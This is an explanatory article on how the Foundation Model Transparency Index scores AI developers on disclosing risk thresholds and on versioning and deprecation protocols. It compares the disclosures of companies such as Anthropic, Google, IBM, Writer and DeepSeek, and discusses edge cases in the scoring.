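# How Transparency Indices Score AI Developers on Risk Thresholds, Model Versioning and Change Logs

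## What is a transparency index, and how does a disclosure become a point?

A transparency index is a scorecard that rates organisations by what they make public about themselves. It is a kind of composite index, which *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes as a measure of a complex construct, used to score or rank entities. The compilers break a subject too broad to measure directly into many small questions, answer each one for every organisation and add up the answers. The best known example in artificial intelligence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). A foundation model, such as Claude or Gemini, is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. In three editions since 2023, the FMTI team has checked what leading developers disclose on 100 items, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers,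 and given each developer a total out of 100.

Three of those items concern how a developer releases a model and changes it afterwards. A developer earns one point for disclosing its risk thresholds, the levels at which it treats a risk as unacceptably high, moderately high or low enough for normal use. It earns another for a public protocol on versioning and deprecation, the rules for naming versions of a model and withdrawing old ones. It earns a third for a public change log, which records what changed from one version to the next.

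### Who runs the index and why it scores companies

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the index, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement of the latest edition by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) houses the project. A five-member board, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on design and presentation, according to the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

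The team has some ties to the companies it scores, and it declares them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the latest edition, reports that CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and IBM. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The paper states that Stanford's industry relationships did not affect the scoring. Readers can partly check this because the team publishes its reason for every point it awards or withholds.

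Most measurement in AI is of models, using benchmarks that give several models the same tasks and compare the results. Wan and colleagues argue that companies should be measured too, because they make the decisions that shape the technology and their incentives influence those decisions. When the index launched, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also hoped it would guide lawmakers towards effective regulation.

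The index scores developers, but many of its 100 items are about a specific model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. The team therefore picks one flagship model per developer, considering the resources that went into the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. For the 2025 edition, the team picked flagships as of May that year, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Other items are about the company, including new ones in 2025 on the organisation chart and on who reviews a model before deployment.

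### Transparency, openness and safety

The index defines transparency as public access to information. Openness is public access to at least a model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that someone with suitable hardware can download and run. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a developer with open weights is not necessarily more transparent. In the 2025 scores, the five developers with open weights average 50 points and the eight with closed weights average about 35. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for all of that difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the closed group's average. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps its weights closed, scores 72.

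Releasing weights directly earns only one point, since "open weights" is one of the 100 indicators. The rest depend on what the developer documents about the model, and open developers often document little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, objected after the first edition that the index measures how well a developer documents a commercial product. That is a fair description of some items, such as terms of use, but hardly of those on training data.

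The FMTI team awards the point for risk thresholds when the public can read a developer's thresholds, without judging whether they are strict enough to be safe. The scoring notes even allow the point to a developer that says it does not consider explicit thresholds when it releases a model, while a developer that keeps demanding thresholds private would not get it. Other scorecards do assess quality. For the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, an expert panel evaluates companies' practices on risk assessment, governance and other dimensions (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

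### One indicator from definition to score

Every indicator has a name, a one-line definition, notes on what satisfies it and, since 2025, an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. The indicator "basic model properties" is a good one to look at because a developer contested the result.

Its definition is the question "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" The notes list five properties: the kinds of input the model accepts, the kinds of output it produces, its size, its components and its architecture. A developer must disclose all five and give the size to at least one significant figure. The example gives a phrase or sentence on each property for an imaginary text model with 70 billion parameters.

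In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 developers. Seven agreed to write a transparency report with an entry for each of the 100 indicators, and had four weeks to do it, or up to six on request. A company can include information it had never published before, and this counts because the team publishes the report. Ten other developers did not take part. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

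The team judged the remaining six companies too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself using company websites, model cards, code repositories, research papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources in parallel, and team members checked what it found. Anthropic was one of the six, and its entry for basic model properties opens with text from the announcement of Claude 4, the flagship model being assessed.

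Two members of the team then independently scored each entry as 0 or 1. There were 1,300 entries, one for each of the 100 indicators for each of the 13 developers. The scorers disagreed on 138 and discussed those until they agreed. Each developer, including those that had submitted nothing, received its draft scores with a written justification and had a week to make a first reply. Long exchanges by email and video call often followed.

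In its reply in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says that it publishes most of this information except the parameter count and architecture, which it considers proprietary. It argues that the team should either award the point or split the indicator into its parts so that the score reflects what it does share. The team followed its notes and gave a final score of 0 because Anthropic discloses the modalities but not the components, size or architecture. Under this binary scoring, a company that had disclosed none of the five would also have received a 0. Anthropic's complaint is the usual one against binary scoring, that partial disclosure adds nothing to the total.

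Many other replies changed scores. Companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, a large gain relative to the final mean of about 41. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A few of the score changes occurred because the team made its criteria consistent across companies.

The notes matter more than the one-line definitions suggest, because under them a developer can often earn a point by stating that it has nothing to disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, for example, IBM earned the points for the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions to the people producing it, and their pay and working conditions by stating that it had acquired no such data for its model. IBM also earned the point on payments for licensed data, although it could not describe its terms with one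 supplier, because under the notes a contract that forbids disclosure is a sufficient reason.

Small differences in the wording of an indicator's notes can decide whether a developer gets the point. IBM gave the same answer for two neighbouring indicators, saying that it does not measure risk before applying its safety training because the raw model is unsuitable for the structured tests. The first indicator covers how well the safety measures work. Under its notes, a developer can get the point by reporting that it "does not mitigate risk in this way", so IBM got the point. The second covers whether outsiders can reproduce the evaluation of those measures. Its notes make an exception only for a developer that does not mitigate risk at all, so IBM got 0.

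### How the points add up

The total score is the sum of the indicators, each worth one point regardless of its importance, so a topic's influence depends on how many indicators the team has written for it. The upstream domain, which covers the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, has 34 indicators. The model domain, which covers the model's properties, risks and release, has 30. The downstream domain, which covers how people use the model and how the developer responds, has 36. Within the upstream domain, data acquisition accounts for 12 points and computing for nine. A change log is worth one point, the same as the amount of computing power used for the final training run, which only IBM and Writer disclosed.

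The three items on thresholds, versioning and change logs belong to a group of eight on release, which closes the model domain as indicators 57 to 64. In order, the eight are:

- the stages of the model's release
- risk thresholds
- the versioning protocol
- the change log
- a roadmap of coming models, features or products
- the top five channels through which the developer distributes the model
- quantization, the numerical precision at which customers on those channels receive the model
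- the terms of use

Wan and colleagues classify release stages and risk thresholds as information about the decision to release, and the versioning protocol and change log as documentation of updates. The 2023 and 2024 editions placed the items on model updates in the downstream domain, so anyone comparing domain scores across years has to account for this.

Together, developers earned 72 of the 104 points available for release, or 69%, compared with 41% for the index as a whole. The table shows the release points next to the totals.

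| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Release (of 8) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 8 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 7 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 7 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 6 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 7 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 6 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 5 | 32 |
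| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 5 | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 3 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 5 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 4 | 14 |

A company's release score is a poor guide to its other scores. Midjourney earned five of its 14 points on release and none in the upstream domain, yet its release score equals OpenAI's. Google, with 41 points overall, has the same release score as Writer and AI21 Labs.

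The published figures for these totals and their mean vary slightly. The mean is 40 in the paper's abstract, 40.69 in the body and 41 on the website. One passage gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, while others give them 46 and 31. The 13 totals in the table add up to 529, for a mean of 40.69, only with the higher scores for Anthropic and Meta.

### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean | Top score | Source of the first reports |
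|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team, from public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | 7 by companies, 6 by the team |

The December 2025 edition was the latest as of early December 2026. Citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to this edition, whose paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

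The mean score rises and then drops sharply. The rise is easier to interpret than the drop because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. Even so, much of the rise came from a change in method. Companies now wrote their own reports, which made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

Totals from 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones, so the 17-point fall in the mean since 2024 does not measure how much less the industry discloses. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025: 55 are new, 36 were made by revising, splitting or merging older ones, and nine are unchanged. Many of the revised indicators are also harder to satisfy. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities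 it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The set of companies also changed, with four newcomers that all scored below the mean, and the team wrote six of the reports.

The new rules explain only part of the fall. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, but Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95 under the same stricter indicators. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them in 2025, and OpenAI, which had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, no longer named one.

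## What earns the point for risk thresholds?

Risk thresholds are indicator 58 of the 2025 edition, defined by the question "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" According to Wan and colleagues, earlier editions covered more broadly how a developer makes its release decisions. Stanford CRFM gives the details in the notes it prints in every company's transparency report, including the one on Anthropic.

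Under the notes, a developer earns the point by disclosing explicit risk thresholds that make three things clear:

- which harmful outcomes the developer scores
- how it arrives at the scores, at least in general terms
- what would lead it to block, delay or change a release

A developer that uses no explicit thresholds can earn the same point by disclosing that fact.

The example disclosure comes from an imaginary developer worried about biological weapons. Its threshold is a model's ability to create such a weapon autonomously. Its current models score "medium" because they cannot do this, although they could speed up the work of a skilled practitioner who has the materials. If a model scored above medium, the developer would delay the release until it had brought the score back down.

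The example sets a looser standard than the notes. It names a harm and an action and explains what a medium score means, but it doesn't mention any test of what the developer's models can do. The team offers it as a satisfactory answer, so describing the levels apparently counts as explaining the scoring.

### Three levels of risk

The notes link the index's three risk levels to a developer's actions. A developer may withhold a model if the risk is unacceptably high, or do more safety screening if the risk is moderately high.

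Google's safety framework, which Google summarises in its report for Stanford CRFM, fits this scheme fairly well. Google defines Critical Capability Levels, abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Well below each of these it sets an alert threshold:

- If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.
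- If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with outside experts if necessary.
- If the available safeguards may not be enough, Google may put deployment or further development on hold.

Meta describes a process with similar outcomes in a passage that Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* includes under another indicator. A leadership team reviews the risk that remains after safeguards and can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

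A developer does not have to disclose all these thresholds to earn the point. IBM disclosed only one, a minimum test score below which it holds back a release, and got the same credit as Google.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Risk ordinarily combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk threshold in this strict sense is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, and a developer can apply it without estimating how often people would be harmed.

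As a hypothetical example of a strict risk threshold, a developer might decide that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its experts estimate that 20 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that without safeguards the model would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. The total added risk would be about 20 in 50,000, or 4 in 10,000, which is four times the limit. If safeguards would stop nine out of ten of these people from getting any help, the added risk falls to 0.4 in 10,000 and the developer can release the model. However, the developer would struggle to defend any of the three estimates used in this calculation.

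One example of a capability threshold, from Anthropic's entry, is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An internal red team tests the model for this ability and writes a report, which a separate team reviews and criticises. A model that reaches the threshold needs stricter protections, which Anthropic calls the ASL-3 Standard.

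Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 Standard. This process does not require Anthropic to estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed.

Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they limit risk only if the developer is right about what those capabilities would lead to. Anthropic says it thinks models with these capabilities would present intolerable risk under its baseline safeguards. Google says it chose its critical levels conservatively and that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to tie its thresholds to risk.

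Some developers assess both a model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to a voluntary international reporting scheme, describes a scorecard that classifies both.

### What the index accepts

The scorers accept capability thresholds, although the indicator has "risk" in its name. The example disclosure is a capability threshold, since it depends on whether a model can make a bioweapon. Amazon got the point, though what it calls "risk thresholds" are descriptions of ability. None of the seven companies that spelled out their thresholds in the reports gave one as the probability of a harm of a given size, so hardly any company could have passed if the scorers had required this.

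Numbers are optional too. Amazon describes its thresholds entirely in words, while IBM gives a figure to one decimal place.

The notes are stricter about action, requiring a developer to say what triggers a block, a delay or some other change to the release. The developer can still keep plenty of discretion, as Google does by saying that its response "may" include a hold.

The requirement to explain the scoring is the least strict of the three. Under the notes, a general explanation is enough, and the scorers accepted entries in which a developer left the decision to expert judgement or did not describe its tests at all.

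### Who earned the point

Eight of the 13 developers scored 1 in their published reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not get the point.

All seven companies that Stanford CRFM (2025) lists as having submitted their own reports earned the point. Of the six whose reports the FMTI team wrote, only Anthropic did. One likely reason for the difference is that companies with a safety framework are more willing to take part. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index scores (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) are among the eight companies that earned the point. Writing a report also gives a company the chance to publish thresholds that nobody outside the company had seen, as Writer did.

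A zero on this indicator is weak evidence that a developer has no thresholds, because it means that the scorers found neither an adequate disclosure of thresholds nor a statement that the developer has none. If any of the five has no explicit thresholds, it could have earned the point by saying so in its reply to the draft scores. None of the eight developers that earned the point did so that way.

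The eight disclosures differ a great deal in what they cover and how precise they are.

| Developer | Harms or abilities covered | Threshold | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction; AI research | Described abilities, some with figures | Stricter protections |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | "High" capability | Safeguards required |
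| Google | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; AI research; deceptive alignment | Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds below them | Risk analysis, safeguards, possibly a hold |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; AI research | Described abilities | No deployment without safeguards |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes | In a linked framework | More testing, more safeguards or approval |
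| IBM | Seven kinds of harmful output | Average of 0.8 on a safety test | Release on hold until safety improves |
| Writer | Toxicity, hallucination, bias, privacy leaks | One trigger for each | Block, delay, retraining or tuning |
| AI21 Labs | Conflict with its rules for model behaviour | Target maximum of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 | More training |

### Thresholds for extreme capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all rely on safety frameworks for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's thresholds are the most specific of those quoted in the reports. Its lower threshold for AI research is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher one is a dramatic acceleration of progress. To meet it, the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model would have to grow in one year as much as it grew in an average two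 years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic also has an earlier checkpoint, at which a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

These figures make the thresholds more precise, but they measure ability and speed, not how much harm Anthropic would tolerate.

Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* describes Amazon's risk thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research in one paragraph each. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough interactive help, beyond what other public tools offer, to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. It crosses the cyberattack threshold if a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, could use it to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the AI research threshold if it could completely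 replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks.

Amazon commits not to deploy a model that exceeds these thresholds without appropriate safeguards. This commitment covers the harms and the action Amazon will take. According to the entry, Amazon evaluates its models before deployment, but the entry doesn't describe how, so the scorers either inferred the method or took it from the framework Amazon names. Their whole justification is one sentence stating that Amazon discloses risk thresholds.

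The scorers gave fuller reasons for OpenAI. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI names its three categories and reports that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of them. The scorers went through the requirements one by one and noted that they found the trigger for action in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI also says that test results inform the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold, but that the decision "reflects holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An outsider with the same test results therefore could not be certain whether a model had reached a threshold. The notes allow this because they require only a general description of the scoring.

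Meta's entry contains only a link to its *Frontier AI Framework*, which describes how the company models threats and assesses risks to decide on access to a model and its further development (Meta, 2025). The scorers accepted the link and recorded in one sentence that Meta discloses risk thresholds. This was within the rules, which require the thresholds to be public but don't require the company to restate them. Anyone checking the point has to find the thresholds in the document, though a later version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, makes this easier with a section headed "Outcomes & Thresholds".

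Because the scoring is binary, Meta's link earns the same point as Anthropic's detailed list. Scores differ much more in assessments that grade quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

### Thresholds for everyday failures

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and they set thresholds for failures that a business customer would notice, such as insults, invented facts and leaked personal data. Their thresholds are pass marks on tests of how a model behaves. They do not fit the definition of a capability threshold, because a model that can produce an insult may still decline to. They are not strict risk thresholds either, because a bad answer to a test prompt does not itself harm anyone.

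IBM's is the clearest of all eight. For any release, as it explains in its report for Stanford CRFM, the model must score at least 0.8 on AttaQ, a published set of test prompts, on average across seven categories:

- explicit content
- deception
- discrimination
- harmful information
- violence
- substance abuse
- leaks of personal information

If the model scores below the threshold, IBM delays the release until it has improved the model's safety. IBM states the harms, the test, the minimum score and the consequence of missing it in two sentences.

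Because the prompts are public, an outsider can also try to check the result. IBM publishes scores for all seven categories, from 0.81 on personal information to 0.87 on deception. They average 0.85, which is above the threshold. However, these scores are for Granite 3.0, not the flagship, Granite 3.3. Elsewhere in the report, IBM lists an AttaQ score of 8.15, which cannot be on the same scale, and does not explain the difference.

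Using an average also means a model could do badly on one kind of harm and still pass, though this doesn't affect whether IBM earns the point. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.3 on personal information would average 0.81, and IBM's rule would not stop its release.

Writer has four separate triggers, which avoids the problem with averages. It lists them in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*:

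- **Toxicity:** if evaluators flag more than 3% of the model's completions on test prompts, Writer blocks the model and does more red teaming.
- **Hallucination:** if the model scores below 75 on F1, a measure of accuracy, in question-answering tests, Writer delays the release and retrains the model.
- **Bias:** if outputs differ by more than 15% across prompts that mention different identities, Writer tunes the model further.
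- **Privacy:** if the model reproduces any memorised personal information in public benchmarks, Writer blocks the release and audits the training.

On paper, Writer's answer is fuller than IBM's because it gives a different action for each failure. But Writer says in the same entry that it had published no formal numeric thresholds when it launched its flagship, Palmyra X5, and it does not say whether these four applied internally at the time. It also disclosed no results from its risk evaluations, for which it scored 0 on another indicator. Customers therefore cannot find out whether Palmyra X5 meets the 3% limit for toxic completions.

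### The closest call

Of the eight developers that earned the point, AI21 Labs came closest to missing it. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* describes a scale for judging how its model responds to malicious prompts. A score of 1 means the response closely follows AI21's rule for the model's behaviour, and a score of 10 means it strongly conflicts with the rule. The target is a score of 5 or lower.

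The harms and the scoring are both clear enough, but the effect on a release is missing. AI21 says that the scores help it to focus future rounds of training, but a developer could do that and still release the model on schedule whatever the scores were. The scorers recognised that this was the difficult part. In their justification, they put the word "target" in quotation marks and treat it as a trigger, reasoning that AI21 specifies scores the model must reach in various phases of alignment, the training that shapes its behaviour.

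Awarding the point is generous on a strict reading of that entry alone. But in the previous entry, on release stages, AI21 explains that it sets safety, quality and performance metrics for each version and keeps training until the model meets them. It then invites selected customers to test the model, and executives sign off the final version after those tests. If the limit of 5 is one of the safety metrics, AI21 does not release a model that exceeds it, and the point is well founded. AI21 could have removed the doubt by adding that it does not release a model whose responses score above 5.

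### A framework with unstated levels

A harder case is a developer that promises to keep risks "within acceptable levels" but never says what the levels are. In its entry, after the long account of its critical levels, Google says that the results of its ethics and safety evaluations "must be within acceptable thresholds" to meet internal policies on matters such as child safety, representational harms and memorisation, but it does not give the thresholds.

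Google's critical levels are enough to justify its point, so the score does not depend on this sentence. On its own, the sentence should have scored 0. It names some harms, mentions evaluations and implies that a model can fail them, but the notes require explicit thresholds, and the sentence does not specify which results would be unacceptable.

Small changes in wording would alter the score. The statements below are invented, and the scores come from applying the notes to them.

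| Statement by the developer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We keep all risks within acceptable levels." | 0 | No specific harm, scoring or trigger |
| "Child-safety results must be within acceptable thresholds before release." | 0 | Names a harm and a condition for release, but no level |
| "We hold a release if over 1% of answers to our child-safety test prompts break our policy." | 1 | States the harm, the scoring, the level and the action |
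| "We delay a release if expert testers find that the model could guide a novice through making a bioweapon." | 1 | States all four in words |
| "We judge each release case by case and use no explicit risk thresholds." | 1 | Meets the alternative condition in the notes |

Scorers are most likely to disagree about the second statement. Someone as lenient as those who scored AI21 might accept it because it makes release depend on a test. But AI21 published its number, and this developer would still need to add one.

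The last statement earns the point even though it commits the developer to less than either of the statements that score 0. It is more useful as disclosure because a customer or regulator who reads it knows that there is no fixed threshold to hold the developer to, whereas "acceptable thresholds" suggests that one exists without specifying it.

The admission also has to be consistent with the rest of the report. Writer claimed a similar exemption from the indicator for how well its safety measures work, stating that it does not mitigate risk in this way. The scorers refused the point because Writer had already described two kinds of training it uses to reduce risk. The same objection would apply to a developer that claimed to have no thresholds after telling its customers that every model meets internal safety thresholds.

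## What earns the point for versioning and deprecation?

Indicator 59 covers what a developer does with a model after releasing it: how it names new versions, which versions it may change, and how it withdraws old ones. Its definition is the question "Is there a disclosed protocol for versioning and deprecation of the model?"

Deprecation is notice that a developer will withdraw a version of a model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. In between, customers can usually keep using the old version while they test a replacement. Companies name these stages differently. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls the notice period "Legacy" and retirement "End-of-Life", while Google calls a stable version "legacy" once a newer one supersedes it.

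### Why customers need fixed versions

Many businesses that build on a model use it by sending requests to the developer or a cloud company, and each request includes the name of a model. That name can identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version, or it can be an alias, which points to whichever version is current. With an alias, the customer gets each new version without editing any code, but the customer's product can change on a day that the developer chooses.

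Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* contains a real example. On 28 May 2025, DeepSeek moved its alias deepseek-reasoner to R1-0528, a new version of its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that the score rose from 70.0 to 87.5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used to test models, and from 57.0 to 71.6 on Aider, a coding test. It also warned that the new version may use more tokens on complex tasks. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token.

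Suppose a company was using deepseek-reasoner to check invoices at the time. The numbers here are invented, but the sequence follows from how an alias works:

1. In April, the company writes its instructions for the model and tests them on 1,000 old invoices. The answers average 2,000 tokens, so the company sets a limit of 4,000 to control its costs.
2. On 28 May, DeepSeek moves the alias. The company's code is the same as before and its requests still succeed.
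3. The new version reasons at greater length and averages 2,800 tokens. The company pays 40% more for its answers, and some of them reach the limit and break off before the result.
4. The company's engineers notice the failures and look for a mistake in their own code, where there isn't one.

The new version does better on all four tests for which DeepSeek gives before-and-after results, but it still breaks the company's product. With a snapshot, the company could have kept the old version running, tested the new one on the same 1,000 invoices and switched when ready. The documentation in the report tells customers to call the aliases and does not mention a way to request the older R1 from DeepSeek's servers.

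Researchers have a similar problem. A researcher might test one way of phrasing mathematics questions in mid-May and another in June, using deepseek-reasoner both times. If the second phrasing does better, the researcher cannot tell whether the phrasing or the new version was responsible. Using the same snapshot for both tests rules out a version change and lets other people repeat the experiment, but only until the developer retires that snapshot. Notice of retirement gives researchers time to finish or rerun their work.

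### From two points to one

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* had separate indicators for a versioning protocol and a deprecation policy, and the 2024 edition kept both. Under the notes on versioning, a developer had to guarantee that a fixed version number always refers to the same model. It could also offer versions that change if it labelled them clearly, for example as "latest". For the deprecation point, the developer had to explain what deprecation meant and what users should do about it.

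In 2025 the FMTI team merged the two. Under the new notes in Stanford CRFM's company reports, a developer earns one point by disclosing how it does four things:

- labels versions of the model
- updates them
- deprecates them
- tells users about them

The example disclosure covers all four. In it, an imaginary developer puts the release date in each version's name and also offers a name ending in "latest" that leads to the newest version. The developer gives users six months' notice before removing a version and explains that they can switch by changing the model's name in their code.

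The merger matters most to a developer with half a protocol.

| What the developer adequately discloses | Points in 2023 and 2024 | Points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning and deprecation | 2 | 1 |
| Versioning only | 1 | 0 |
| Deprecation only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

It makes sense to require versioning and deprecation together, because a snapshot that the developer can withdraw tomorrow is not much use to a business, and neither is six months' notice of retirement if the model can change in the meantime. The drawback, as usual with binary scoring, is that a developer with only half a protocol earns nothing.

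The 2025 notes are looser than the old ones in one respect, because they require a developer to explain how it updates its versions but not to guarantee that any version will stay the same. They also set no minimum notice period, so a developer could earn the point by clearly explaining that it gives one week's warning.

Unlike the notes on risk thresholds, the notes on versioning and deprecation give no credit for admitting that there is no protocol. This difference is hard to justify, because a customer who knows that a model may change or disappear without warning can plan for it, for instance by keeping a second supplier ready.

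### Who earned the point

Wan and colleagues say that six of the 13 developers do not disclose a protocol: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. That leaves seven that earned the point: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer. All but Alibaba and Anthropic wrote their own reports.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a zero because the scorers found nothing about a versioning protocol. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also scored zero, although the scorers acknowledged in their justifications that each had disclosed part of one. The table compares these four with two developers that earned the point.

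| Developer | Labels and updates | Deprecation and notice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated snapshots that do not change; aliases that move to the newest | At least six months' notice, by email and in the documentation | 1 |
| Google | New numbers for substantial advances; defined stages for stable models | Retirement dates, with details on its cloud platform | 1 |
| Mistral | Dated names; a "latest" alias | A page listing deprecated and retired models | 0 |
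| DeepSeek | Dated versions; aliases | Nothing on deprecation | 0 |
| Meta | Names made of a family and a version number | Nothing | 0 |
| Amazon | No published protocol | Lifecycle stages on Amazon Bedrock | 0 |

### What separates a pass from a fail

Of the two disclosures that earned the point, Anthropic's is more useful to customers because they can work out from it when a model may change. In the documentation that Stanford CRFM quotes, Anthropic says that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change, so a customer who calls a snapshot gets the same model until it is retired. Anthropic also offers aliases "for convenience during development and testing" and typically moves them to a new snapshot within a week of its release, so the model behind an alias may change then. Anthropic emails affected customers before it retires a model. It promises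 at least six months' notice for publicly released models, but that promise has a footnote that the report does not reproduce.

In its entry for Stanford CRFM, Google explains its versioning system mainly by defining terms. A stable model is a released version that Google supports for production use. The latest stable model is the one Google recommends for new projects and for anyone moving from an earlier version. A legacy model is a stable model that the latest one has superseded, and a retired model is one that Google has permanently switched off. Google gives a model a new number when its abilities advance substantially, as it did when it first introduced thinking.

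Google also discloses that it sometimes renames versions after release. In its example, a version first called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" might later be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" because a newer preview from May now has the old name. A reader would need to know the date of an article about Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview to tell which version it describes.

Google's entry covers the four requirements, but it does not give a notice period or state outright that a stable model never changes. It refers readers to Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, for details of each version's lifecycle. The scorers concluded that Google describes how it deprecates versions and communicates with users.

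Mistral came close to the same result. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a page where Mistral says it deprecates and retires older models as newer ones arrive, and that the page shows which models are available, deprecated or retired. The flagship's name, mistral-medium-2505, includes its release date, May 2025. An alias, mistral-medium-latest, pointed to the same version at the time. The scorers accepted the date-based naming but decided Mistral does not disclose its process for deprecation or communication.

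Google and Mistral differ fairly little. Both publish the status of their models, and neither entry includes a notice period. Google explains what each status means for a user, such as which version to move to and whether a retired model still works. The passages in Mistral's entry show that a user can find out that a model is deprecated, but not how Mistral would announce it or how much notice the user would get. The scorers' decision is defensible, but another pair of scorers could reasonably have accepted the status page as communication. Mistral did not write its own report, and one sentence from the company about notice would probably have settled the question.

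Meta's zero is much clearer. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's report is one sentence explaining that each model's name combines its family and version, as in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. The scorers accepted this as a versioning protocol but found nothing about deprecation or communication. Meta wrote this report itself, so the omission did not result from the FMTI team overlooking a page.

### Amazon's change of answer

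Amazon had given a fuller answer in 2024, when the index scored an earlier model, Titan Text Express. Amazon disclosed that it gives its models numbered versions and notifies customers about changes. In 2025 the index scored Nova Premier, and Amazon wrote in its report for Stanford CRFM that it "does not publicly disclose versioning protocols" for its Nova models. The company added that Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, assigns a lifecycle stage to every model.

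The scorers gave Amazon 0. They credited it with information about deprecation but found none about versioning.

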